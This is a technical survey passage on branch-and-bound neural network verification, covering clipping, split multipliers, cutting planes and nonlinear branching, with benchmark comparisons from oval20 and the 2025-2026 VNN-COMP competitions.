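With several constraints, the program optimizes one multiplier at a time, holding the others fixed. This can miss the best combination, but by weak duality any non-negative multipliers give a valid bound. On one hard ACAS Xu problem, *Clip-and-Verify* reports an average error of 0.00085 relative to the exact LP and an average time of 0.0028 seconds per round. Gurobi, limited to 10 simplex iterations, had an error of 0.0007 but took 2.47 seconds. PDLP, a first-order LP solver, was limited to 20 iterations and returned no solution, and therefore no valid bound, in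 38 percent of calls.

Large networks still have too many neurons to do this for all of them in every subproblem, so the verifier ranks the unstable neurons with a score adapted from BaBSR and applies complete clipping only to the highest-ranked ones in each layer. Only the smaller box tightens the bounds of the other neurons.

### Fewer subproblems, but not always less time

Three benchmarks where the verifier splits the input box show how much clipping reduces the search. The times are totals over the verified problems.

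| Benchmark | Method | Subproblems | Time | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC | No clipping | 142.3 million | 115 s | 40 |
| LSNC | Relaxed, after splitting | 66.4 million | 98 s | 40 |
| LSNC | Complete | 5.3 million | 84 s | 40 |
| ACAS Xu | No clipping | 7.2 million | 281 s | 138 |
| ACAS Xu | Relaxed, after splitting | 2.6 million | 150 s | 139 |
| ACAS Xu | Complete | 1.5 million | 169 s | 139 |
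| nn4sys | No clipping | 4.4 million | 1,581 s | 194 |
| nn4sys | Relaxed, after splitting | 2.3 million | 1,166 s | 194 |
| nn4sys | Complete | 2.1 million | 2,846 s | 194 |

On LSNC, which concerns neural network controllers, complete clipping reduces the number of subproblems by 96 percent but the running time by only 27 percent. On nn4sys, it halves the number of subproblems but nearly doubles the running time. The verifier handles simple subproblems very quickly in batches, so removing one saves little time, and complete clipping adds work to each remaining subproblem.

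It helps more clearly on very long searches. One task was to verify the stability of a controller for a drone moving in two dimensions, over a large range of states. Without clipping, the verifier did not finish within three days. Relaxed clipping needed 58 hours and 2.6 billion subproblems, while complete clipping needed 22 hours and 1.1 billion. For a version with a larger range of states, only complete clipping finished, in 29 hours.

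When the verifier splits neurons, it uses clipping together with the multipliers β, which still enforce the splits in the final bound. The next table compares β-CROWN with and without clipping. Times and subproblem counts are averages per verified problem.

| Benchmark | Verified | Time | Subproblems |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 45.5% → 45.5% | 5.3 → 1.4 s | 12,621 → 1,037 |
| oval22 | 66.7% → 73.3% | 29.4 → 28.2 s | 30,950 → 20,191 |
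| CIFAR-100 | 59.5% → 63.0% | 8.2 → 6.6 s | 1,536 → 153 |
| TinyImageNet | 67.5% → 70.0% | 8.7 → 9.5 s | 831 → 188 |

The first row is the easiest to interpret, because both versions verified the same share of problems. In the other rows, the version with clipping also solved problems that the version without it could not, and these are probably harder than average. In the same experiments, clipping also helped BICCOS, a verifier that already uses inferred cuts, raising the share of problems it verified from 60.5 to 65.5 percent on CIFAR-100 and from 69 to 72 percent on TinyImageNet.

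Clipping more neurons can make verification slower. On another CIFAR-10 network, complete clipping of 20 selected neurons per layer cut the average number of subproblems from 6,109 to 4,462 and verified two more problems in about the same time (4.24 seconds instead of 4.20). Clipping every neuron cut the average to 1,882 subproblems but took 8.23 seconds. *Clip-and-Verify* reports in its text that the selection saves up to 19 percent of the time here, but the measured averages show no saving. On LSNC, however, the total time fell steadily as the share of clipped neurons rose to 100 percent.

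Memory also limits complete clipping, which needs space proportional to the product of the number of subproblems in the batch, the number of neurons in the widest layer, and the number of constraints.

### Splitting a curve at a chosen point

A ReLU has only one sensible place to split, because it is linear on either side of zero. Other functions have no point that splits them into linear pieces. The sigmoid, an S-shaped activation function, is curved on both sides of any split, and a sine wave may bend several times between l and u. Some networks also multiply neurons together, so a single operation has two inputs that the verifier could split.

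GenBaB, which Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, introduced, divides the interval [l, u] of a value z at some point p. One subproblem has z ≤ p and the other z ≥ p. The verifier computes new lines above and below the function for each part, and enforces the split with a Lagrange multiplier as in β-CROWN. In the notation used here, the added terms are

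β(z − p) for z ≤ p, and β(p − z) for z ≥ p.

Each term is zero or negative inside its own case, so the proof of validity does not change. The coefficient of z changes by β, as with a ReLU, and the bound also gains the constant −βp or +βp, which vanishes for a ReLU because p = 0. The larger difference is that a sigmoid neuron still has a relaxation to optimize after the split, along with the multiplier, because its entry in D is still the slope of a bounding line, whereas a ReLU's entry is exactly 0 or 1.

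Shi and colleagues choose p to minimize the total area between the upper and lower lines in the two parts. They do this before verification for every pair of limits on a fine grid from −5 to 5 and store the results in a table. The calculation runs once per network and takes between 49 seconds for a network with sigmoids and about 12 minutes for one with multiplications.

A new rule, BBPS, also replaces BaBSR for choosing which neuron to split. BaBSR estimates the effect of a split by propagating one step back and then dropping the remaining linear terms. BBPS instead substitutes the neuron's stored linear bounds, which are functions of the input. Clipping later reused these bounds.

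The next table gives the number of CIFAR-10 problems verified out of 100, for networks with four layers of 100 neurons. Shi and colleagues had removed the problems that plain CROWN could prove and those for which an attack found a counterexample.

| Activation | No branching | BaBSR, midpoint | BBPS, midpoint | BBPS, optimized point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 28 | 34 | 57 | 58 |
| Tanh | 25 | 34 | 48 | 49 |
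| Sine | 4 | 9 | 56 | 60 |
| GeLU | 44 | 64 | 74 | 82 |

Most of the improvement for sigmoid, tanh and sine comes from choosing better neurons to split. For GeLU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, the choice of split point matters most. None of these comparisons removes the multipliers β, so they do not measure how much β contributes when the activation functions are curved.

Networks that mix ReLUs with other operations gain less from the extra splits. Across four small Vision Transformers, a type of image classifier that contains multiplications, divisions and exponentials, branching raised the number of verified problems from 22 to 242, but splitting only the ReLUs gave 235. The pattern is similar on a power-grid benchmark, which checks whether a network's plan for running power plants satisfies physical constraints that involve sines and products. One of its 23 problems has a known counterexample.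 Of the other 22, the verifier proved 16 without branching, 21 by splitting ReLUs with BBPS, and all of them with GenBaB.

Clipping works unchanged for a split z ≤ p, because this constraint also becomes a linear inequality on the input. On a Vision Transformer benchmark, *Clip-and-Verify* raised the share of instances verified from 59 to 61 percent and roughly halved the average time.

### Why completeness no longer follows

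β-CROWN is complete because the search eventually reaches leaves in which every ReLU is linear. A network with curved functions never reaches such a leaf, however many splits the verifier makes.

A variation on the example by Xu and colleagues shows what can go wrong. Let x range over [−1, 1], and let the output be x² − x², with two separate nodes that compute the squares. The output is always zero, so f ≥ 0 holds. On an interval of width w, the best line above x² joins its two endpoints, and the best line below it is the tangent at the midpoint. These lines are parallel and lie w²/4 apart. The bound is therefore −w²/4, even with perfect multipliers:

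| Equal pieces | Width | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −0.0625 |
| 16 | 0.125 | −0.0039 |

The bound approaches zero but never reaches it, so the search never ends. With ReLUs in place of the squares, two splits and suitable multipliers were enough.

The search can still succeed if the property holds with some margin. For the output f = x² − x² + 0.01, 16 pieces are enough to prove that f is positive. The relaxation error shrinks as the intervals do, so a property that holds with a positive margin should eventually be provable if the search keeps narrowing every relevant interval and the optimization finds good enough multipliers. But unlike with N unstable ReLUs, where 2ᴺ cases are always enough, no fixed number of splits works for all properties, because the number needed depends on the margin, which is unknown in advance.

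### Constraints in global optimization

Multipliers can also enforce constraints that don't come from a split or a network. *GEAR* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies bound propagation to general optimization problems, where the goal is to minimize f₀(x) over a box, subject to nonlinear constraints fᵢ(x) ≤ 0. The functions may contain products, quotients, logarithms and sines.

GEAR divides the input box and does not split intermediate values, so it has no split multipliers. Its multipliers enforce the problem's own constraints, much as λ enforces cuts in GCP-CROWN. For each box, propagation gives a linear function aᵢ·x + cᵢ below every fᵢ. Any permitted point must satisfy aᵢ·x + cᵢ ≤ 0, so for every λ ≥ 0 the minimum over the box of

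a₀·x + c₀ + Σ λᵢ(aᵢ·x + cᵢ)

is a valid lower bound on the objective in that box. GCP-CROWN adds its multipliers during the backward pass, and a change in λ requires another pass. GEAR adds them after propagation has reached the input, so it can test new multipliers with a single matrix-vector product per box. In exchange, the bound cannot exceed the optimum of the LP formed by these fixed linear functions. GEAR uses both kinds of clipping to tighten the functions themselves. For complete clipping it uses gradient steps, because optimizing one multiplier at a time becomes slow when a problem has many constraints.

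An optimizer has to compare each lower bound with the objective value at the best feasible point found so far, rather than with zero as a verifier does. If that point is poor, even a tight lower bound may not be enough to discard a box. GEAR therefore also uses the GPU to search for good feasible points, starting from the point that minimizes the expression above.

Zhou and colleagues tested GEAR on 505 problems with a limit of 180 seconds each. It solved 421, compared with 401 for Gurobi and 364 for SCIP, an open-source solver. GEAR solved 16 problems that none of the six global solvers in the comparison could, all with exponential, logarithmic or trigonometric terms. It failed to solve 22 that at least one of the six could. Its advantage is limited to small and medium-sized problems, and it solved none with more than 1,000 variables. On easy problems, it took seconds while the fastest competitor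 took hundredths of a second.

In an experiment that added components one after another, the constraint multipliers and clipping together raised the number of solved problems from 269 to 366. This was the largest gain from any of the GPU components, but the experiment did not measure the effects of the two separately.

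## How much faster and stronger complete verifiers became

Most new versions of neural network verifiers changed several things at once, so a shorter running time alone does not show how much the multipliers contributed. A few comparisons involve versions similar enough to give some idea.

### The oval20 benchmark

When β-CROWN appeared, oval20 was a common test for complete verifiers. It contains 100 properties for each of three CIFAR-10 networks, called Base, Wide and Deep. For each property, the verifier must determine whether small changes to one image can make the network score a particular wrong label above the correct one. Wang and colleagues allowed an hour per property. The table gives the average time and the share of timeouts.

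| Verifier | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR with an LP solver | 2,368 s, 36% | 2,871 s, 49% | 2,751 s, 39% |
| BDD+ with BaBSR branching | 808 s, 20% | 506 s, 10% | 266 s, 4% |
| Fast-and-Complete | 695 s, 17% | 496 s, 9% | 106 s, 1% |
| BaDNB (BDD+ with FSB branching) | 309 s, 7% | 166 s, 4% | 10.5 s, 0% |
| β-CROWN with BaBSR branching | 226 s, 6% | 118 s, 3% | 6.1 s, 0% |
| β-CROWN with FSB branching | 118 s, 3% | 78 s, 2% | 5.7 s, 0% |

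BDD+ computes bounds on a GPU by Lagrangian decomposition, a different way of using multipliers. FSB, short for filtered smart branching, takes the few splits that BaBSR ranks highest, computes bounds for each, and chooses the split that improves the bounds most. Wang and colleagues measured only the two β-CROWN rows and took the other figures from the developers' papers, so the hardware differs between rows.

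Timeouts account for most of the average running time of the faster verifiers. If each timeout counts as a full hour, the three timeouts of β-CROWN with FSB on Base contribute 108 of its 118 seconds, and the 97 properties it settled took an average of about 10.5 seconds each. By the same calculation, Fast-and-Complete averaged about 100 seconds on each of the 83 properties it settled, and BaBSR with an LP solver averaged about 1,675 seconds on each of the 64 it settled.

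β-CROWN's average time on Base also falls by half when FSB replaces BaBSR. But the settled properties take almost the same time with either rule (10.7 and 10.5 seconds), so nearly all of the gain comes from three fewer timeouts.

GCP-CROWN, which Zhang and colleagues ran with cuts from a MIP solver, was the first verifier to settle every property in oval20, and it took less than five seconds on average. Most of this improvement again comes from a few hard properties. Strong verifiers could then no longer be ranked by how many oval20 properties they solved, and later comparisons used harder problems.

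### The share of the multipliers

Of the verifiers in the table, Fast-and-Complete is the most similar to β-CROWN without split multipliers. Compared with Fast-and-Complete, β-CROWN with BaBSR branching reduced timeouts from 17 to 6 on Base and from 9 to 3 on Wide. Faster hardware is unlikely to be the main reason, since β-CROWN on a single CPU core was still far faster on Base than Fast-and-Complete on a GPU. The CPU run probably also benefited from FSB, though.

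When both methods use BaBSR branching, β-CROWN reduces timeouts relative to BDD+ from 20 to 6 on Base and from 10 to 3 on Wide. When both use FSB, it reduces them from 7 to 3 on Base and from 4 to 2 on Wide. Because the branching rule is the same in each comparison, these results suggest that a substantial part of the gain comes from β-CROWN's bounds or how fast it computes them. They do not measure the effect of adding β to CROWN, because BDD+ is a different method.

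Better bounds should leave fewer subproblems to examine, but the measured averages do not always fall.

| Verifier | Subproblems, Base | Per second, Base | Subproblems, Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR with an LP solver | 1,021 | 0.4 | 401 |
| Fast-and-Complete | 119,523 | 172 | 2,455 |
| β-CROWN with BaBSR | 509,609 | 2,254 | 205 |
| β-CROWN with FSB | 208,018 | 1,759 | 41 |

The rates are the average counts divided by the average times. On Deep, where almost every property finishes, the counts mostly reflect how much work a proof takes. β-CROWN needs far fewer subproblems than Fast-and-Complete there, although Fast-and-Complete's one timeout may inflate its average. On Base, the counts probably depend more on speed, because β-CROWN with BaBSR spends about 96 percent of its total time on the six properties it never settles, and a faster verifier examines more subproblems within the one-hour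 limit.

The multipliers add a little work to each subproblem, so they cannot directly explain why β-CROWN processes ten times as many subproblems per second as Fast-and-Complete. But they save time by making the occasional LP checks unnecessary. Differences in code and hardware may explain the rest of the difference in speed.

Branching rules can still be improved without changing the bounds. In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared FSB with a rule that simulates two levels of splits instead of one, using a recent version of α,β-CROWN on an A100 GPU. Because the simulation takes time, they applied the new rule only in the first five rounds, to 15 candidate neurons, and then returned to FSB. Extra work is most likely to help on early splits because they affect the whole search.

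The tests used six sets of problems from MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. For properties that needed branch and bound, the mean time fell by 8 to 22 percent, depending on the set. Lookahead solved one more problem on two of the sets and the same number on the other four. The paper also lists average speedups of 15 to 24 percent, but not all of them match the mean times.

This gain is much smaller than the one from replacing BaBSR with FSB in 2021, at least for this verifier. Davis and colleagues added lookahead to BaBSR in Marabou, which computes its bounds on a CPU, and this raised the number of problems solved on one benchmark from 30 to 47.

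### Stopping the search early

Branch and bound yields a valid bound whenever it stops, so Wang and colleagues also compared β-CROWN with incomplete verifiers, which compute one tight bound without a full search.

One competitor was SDP-FO, which uses semidefinite programming to constrain products of neuron values as well as the values themselves. It usually gives tighter bounds than linear relaxations but takes far longer. Another was PRIMA, which constrains groups of neurons together. MN-BaB later used PRIMA's constraints in branch and bound. The table gives the percentage of 200 test images that each method verified on four of the seven networks compared. The upper limit is the percentage of images for which attacks found no counterexample.

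| Network | CROWN | SDP-FO | PRIMA | β-CROWN | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 1.0 | 43.4 | 44.5 | 70.5 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 35.5 | 39.6 | 41.5 | 44.0 | 50.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | 23.5 | 39.6 | 37.5 | 41.5 | 53.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 21.5 | 32.8 | 38.0 | 46.5 | 65.0 |

β-CROWN verified more images than either competitor on all seven networks. It took between 6 and 50 seconds per image on average, while SDP-FO took more than 20 hours. Running SDP-FO on 200 images would have needed about 5,400 GPU-hours, so Wang and colleagues quoted its published results. They note that SDP-FO sometimes has trouble converging, which may be one reason why a relaxation that is tighter in theory verified fewer images.

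β-CROWN showed a similar advantage on another set of networks. On a small convolutional MNIST network, it verified 72.7 percent of images, close to the upper limit of 73.2 percent, while PRIMA verified 59.8 percent. On a fully connected network with five layers of 100 neurons, β-CROWN verified 69.9 percent and PRIMA 51.0 percent. But on the fully connected network, β-CROWN used 80 percent of its allotted time to tighten some intermediate bounds with a MIP solver before branching, so part of the gain on such networks comes from the MIP solver.

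### Adding cuts to the same search

*Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* controls for more of these differences by rerunning β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN alongside BICCOS, with FSB branching for all three. Some of the results appeared earlier as percentages, but the table gives them all as numbers of proofs. The last column counts the properties with no known counterexample, some of which may still be false.

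| Problems | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN with MIP cuts | BICCOS | No known counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven small networks, 200 images each | 720 | 753 | 788 | 830 |
| oval22 | 20 | 25 | 26 | 29 |
| CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, 2022 | 70 | 69 | 72 | 95 |
| CIFAR-100, 2024 | 119 | 119 | 125 | 168 |
| TinyImageNet, 2024 | 135 | 134 | 140 | 157 |

On the seven small networks from the comparison with SDP-FO, β-CROWN left 110 images undecided. MIP cuts settled a net 33 of these, and BICCOS settled 68. The BICCOS figure comes from its automatic version, which can also use MIP cuts. With inferred cuts alone, the total was 772, so more than half of the improvement did not need the MIP solver.

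Cuts helped less on the larger networks. On CIFAR-100, β-CROWN left 49 properties undecided, and BICCOS proved six more than β-CROWN. On TinyImageNet, β-CROWN left 22 undecided, and BICCOS proved five more. MIP cuts did not help on either benchmark because CPLEX produced none.

GCP-CROWN also verified twice as many problems on oval21 as α,β-CROWN, the 2021 winner of the annual verification competition. The two are versions of the same tool, a year apart.

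Tighter constraints do not always lead to more proofs within a time limit. MN-BaB uses constraints on groups of neurons that β-CROWN lacks, but it verified fewer images on all four small CIFAR-10 networks for which both have results. On CNN-A-Mix, for example, it verified 35.0 percent and β-CROWN verified 42.5 percent. MN-BaB also had more time, with 600 seconds per problem compared with 200 for β-CROWN. These are separate programs and ran on different hardware, but the result fits the earlier finding that tighter bounds can take too long to compute.

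On the combined CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmark from 2022, β-CROWN verified 70 problems in its rerun, MN-BaB verified 60, and VeriNet, another branch-and-bound tool, verified 48. The MN-BaB and VeriNet figures come from that year's competition, so this row also mixes old and new hardware.

Average times are even harder to compare across papers. For β-CROWN on CNN-A-Mix, the average fell from 49.6 seconds in the 2021 paper to 4.78 seconds in the rerun, while the share of verified images rose by only one percentage point. Newer hardware and code probably helped, but the later average covers only verified images, so it excludes the undecided ones, which usually take the longest. Cutting planes also add time. In reruns on oval22, the average rose from 23 seconds for β-CROWN to 60 seconds for BICCOS, partly because BICCOS solved problems that the other verifiers could not.

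### The competition up to 2025

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared complete tools every year since 2020. Participants submit programs and settings, and the organizers run them on rented machines of equal cost. In recent editions, the organizers have scaled the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool earns 100 points, which gives a benchmark with 12 problems the same weight as one with 1,080.

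α,β-CROWN won in 2021, shortly after β-CROWN appeared. Wang and colleagues report that it had the highest total score and solved the most problems on eight benchmarks. It won again in 2022, when it included GCP-CROWN, and in 2024, when BICCOS was part of it. These wins show that the methods belonged to a successful tool, but not how many problems each method solved.

In 2025, seven tools were ranked on 16 regular benchmarks. Kaulen and colleagues list the following order and methods:

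| Place | Tool | Main method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | Linear bound propagation with branch and bound |
| 2 | NeuralSAT | Clause learning, as in satisfiability solvers, with bounds on the neurons |
| 3 | PyRAT | Zonotopes, with branch and bound |
| 4 | CORA | Zonotopes, splitting inputs and neurons |
| 5 | NNV | Star sets |
| 6 | nnenum | Star sets, on a CPU |
| 7 | SobolBox | Sampling and numerical optimization |

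Zonotopes and star sets are shapes that a verifier pushes forward through the network to enclose all possible outputs. A zonotope is symmetric and is described by a centre and a list of directions. A star set adds linear constraints on how far the shape extends in these directions, which makes it more flexible but usually requires solving LPs.

The table does not fully separate these approaches, because the tools share components. NeuralSAT, for example, uses the same auto_LiRPA library as α,β-CROWN. The α,β-CROWN entry also added clipping that year, so its win cannot be credited to the multipliers and cuts alone.

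### The 2026 competition

The regular track in 2026 had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 problems. α,β-CROWN won again, but a new tool called Vibecheck came close. Ladner and colleagues give these results for the first seven of the 13 tools:

| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Incorrect or missing counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
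| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. The tool combines zonotopes, star sets, a MIP solver, bound propagation with optimized slopes, and a GPU-based search. Its short description mentions neither split multipliers nor cuts. Vibecheck proved 125 of the 200 CIFAR-100 properties, two fewer than α,β-CROWN, and both tools proved 139 on TinyImageNet. If its search works without split multipliers, another method can achieve similar results, but the description is too short to confirm that it does.

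α,β-CROWN also won the extended track, six benchmarks that fewer than half of the participants had voted for. It scored the full 600 points, ahead of Vibecheck with 574 and PyRAT with 478. Some of these problems compare two networks or relate several inputs to one another. On one set of 50 that compares pairs of aircraft collision networks, α,β-CROWN solved all 50 and PyRAT 40.

The 150-point penalty lowered NeuralSAT's ranking. NeuralSAT solved 963 of 1,080 problems on safeNLP, a benchmark of small sentence classifiers, but received 86 penalties. Its points came to 9,630 − 12,900 = −3,270, which gave it a score of zero on the benchmark. If those 86 answers had been timeouts, it would have scored about 89 on safeNLP and finished third overall, just ahead of PyRAT.

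α,β-CROWN lost points in the same way on SoundnessBench, the benchmark with hidden counterexamples. It solved 59 of the 60 problems and Vibecheck solved 53, but its one penalty put it behind, with 440 points to 530. Agate, an early version of a new tool, had 955 penalties and scored zero overall. Its developer traced the poor result partly to a late programming error that produced invalid counterexamples.

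### What a score shows about one component

The 2026 scores show which tool solved the most problems under the rules. They are a weaker guide to bounds or multipliers, partly because a counterexample earns as many points as a proof. α,β-CROWN beat Vibecheck by 65.4 points, and 38.9 of those came from a benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers, where it found 36 counterexamples and Vibecheck found 22. No tool proved any property on that benchmark, so this part of the lead does not reflect better proofs.

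Some results counted as proofs may not be proofs. SobolBox evaluates a network at many sampled inputs and then searches for its extreme outputs. If it finds no violation, it can report that the property holds, although a violation may lie between the samples. Its developer calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox still earned full scores on two benchmarks because no other tool found counterexamples to its verdicts.

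A benchmark of small Vision Transformers has a similar weakness. Its designers had removed almost all problems with known counterexamples, so there was little chance of exposing a false proof. The tool ACT scored 100 points by reporting that all 200 properties held, while α,β-CROWN proved 123 and scored 61.5. ACT's answers may be correct, but this benchmark cannot show whether they are, and ACT had ten penalties on other benchmarks.

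The choice of problems could also favor a tool. The α,β-CROWN team, sometimes with collaborators, proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks. This does not explain α,β-CROWN's win, because it scored the full 100 points on each of the other 17. It lost points only on the seven its team proposed, where Vibecheck scored slightly higher in total.

Two simpler tools help show what branching adds. SuperSimple first searches for counterexamples, then tries CROWN and optimized slopes, without branching. Bright runs branch and bound on a GPU, with β-CROWN listed among its bounding methods, and can pass subproblems to a MIP solver. The table gives the number of proofs on benchmarks that all three tools entered.

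| Benchmark | SuperSimple | Bright | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware classifiers | 120 | 120 | 121 |
| CORA image classifiers | 21 | 23 | 25 |
| ACAS Xu | 54 | 133 | 139 |
| safeNLP | 161 | 278 | 418 |
| ReluSplitter | 28 | 58 | 96 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0 | 89 | 127 |
| TinyImageNet | 0 | 104 | 139 |

On the first two benchmarks, a single optimized bound is enough for nearly every proof, so split multipliers make little difference. On ACAS Xu and the larger image classifiers, branching matters much more. SuperSimple's zeros are partly due to the benchmark designers removing problems that plain CROWN could prove. SuperSimple also ran on a CPU, which may have been too slow for the larger networks.

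The ReluSplitter benchmark tests the effect of unstable neurons more directly. It contains networks rewritten to compute the same function with more unstable neurons, along with the originals for comparison. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 problems, while Bright solved 82 and SuperSimple 52. These counts include problems solved by finding a counterexample.

Over the whole regular track, SuperSimple found 85 percent as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27 percent as many proofs. Within the available time and hardware, the remaining proofs required something beyond one optimized bound. The difference between Bright and α,β-CROWN is harder to interpret because α,β-CROWN adds cuts and clipping but also has different code, settings and branching rules, and because Bright was still under development.

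A fair test of β would run the same program twice with the same branching rule, time limit and hardware, but fix the multipliers at zero in one run. The competition does not include such runs. It also lets participants tune their tools for each benchmark, although NeuralSAT's developers say their tool needs no tuning. Ladner and colleagues list less tuning as one goal for future editions.

### The largest networks

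The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the network's properties, Vibecheck proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT each proved 15. The properties range from allowing changes to a single pixel to allowing changes to all 150,528 input values. If only a few pixels can change, many neurons may keep the same sign throughout the allowed region, so even a very large network can be manageable.

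Some other large networks also have few free inputs. In one family with up to 67 million parameters, the networks have only two inputs, and most of their weights are zero. α,β-CROWN and four other tools each solved all 32 problems on these networks. An image-generation benchmark includes networks with up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. α,β-CROWN solved 20 of its 21 problems.

Reported parameter counts also vary between papers. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* gives 14.4 to 31.6 million for networks in the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues give 2.5 to 3.8 million for the networks they used under the same benchmark names. In 2026, α,β-CROWN left 40 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems and 23 of the 200 TinyImageNet problems unsolved, with a limit of about 100 seconds per problem.

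Small networks can be harder to verify than large ones. The Vision Transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters, yet α,β-CROWN could not settle 77 of their 200 properties. The network in a benchmark on the stability of a drone controller has only 275 parameters. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 problems in that benchmark, but no other tool solved more than nine.

In a larger test outside the competition, α,β-CROWN checked 10,000 properties on each of six image classifiers trained to be easier to verify, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. It settled about 95 percent of the 60,000 properties and timed out on the other 2,994. The competition then drew 60 problems from this test, deliberately including 18 that had timed out. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60, and Vibecheck solved 33.

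Network width and the size of the allowed changes both affected how difficult verification was. For CIFAR-10 with changes of at most 2/255 per pixel, α,β-CROWN had 658 timeouts on the standard network and 1,433 on a wider one. With changes of up to 8/255, for which the developers trained separate networks, it had 134 on the standard network and 132 on the wider one.
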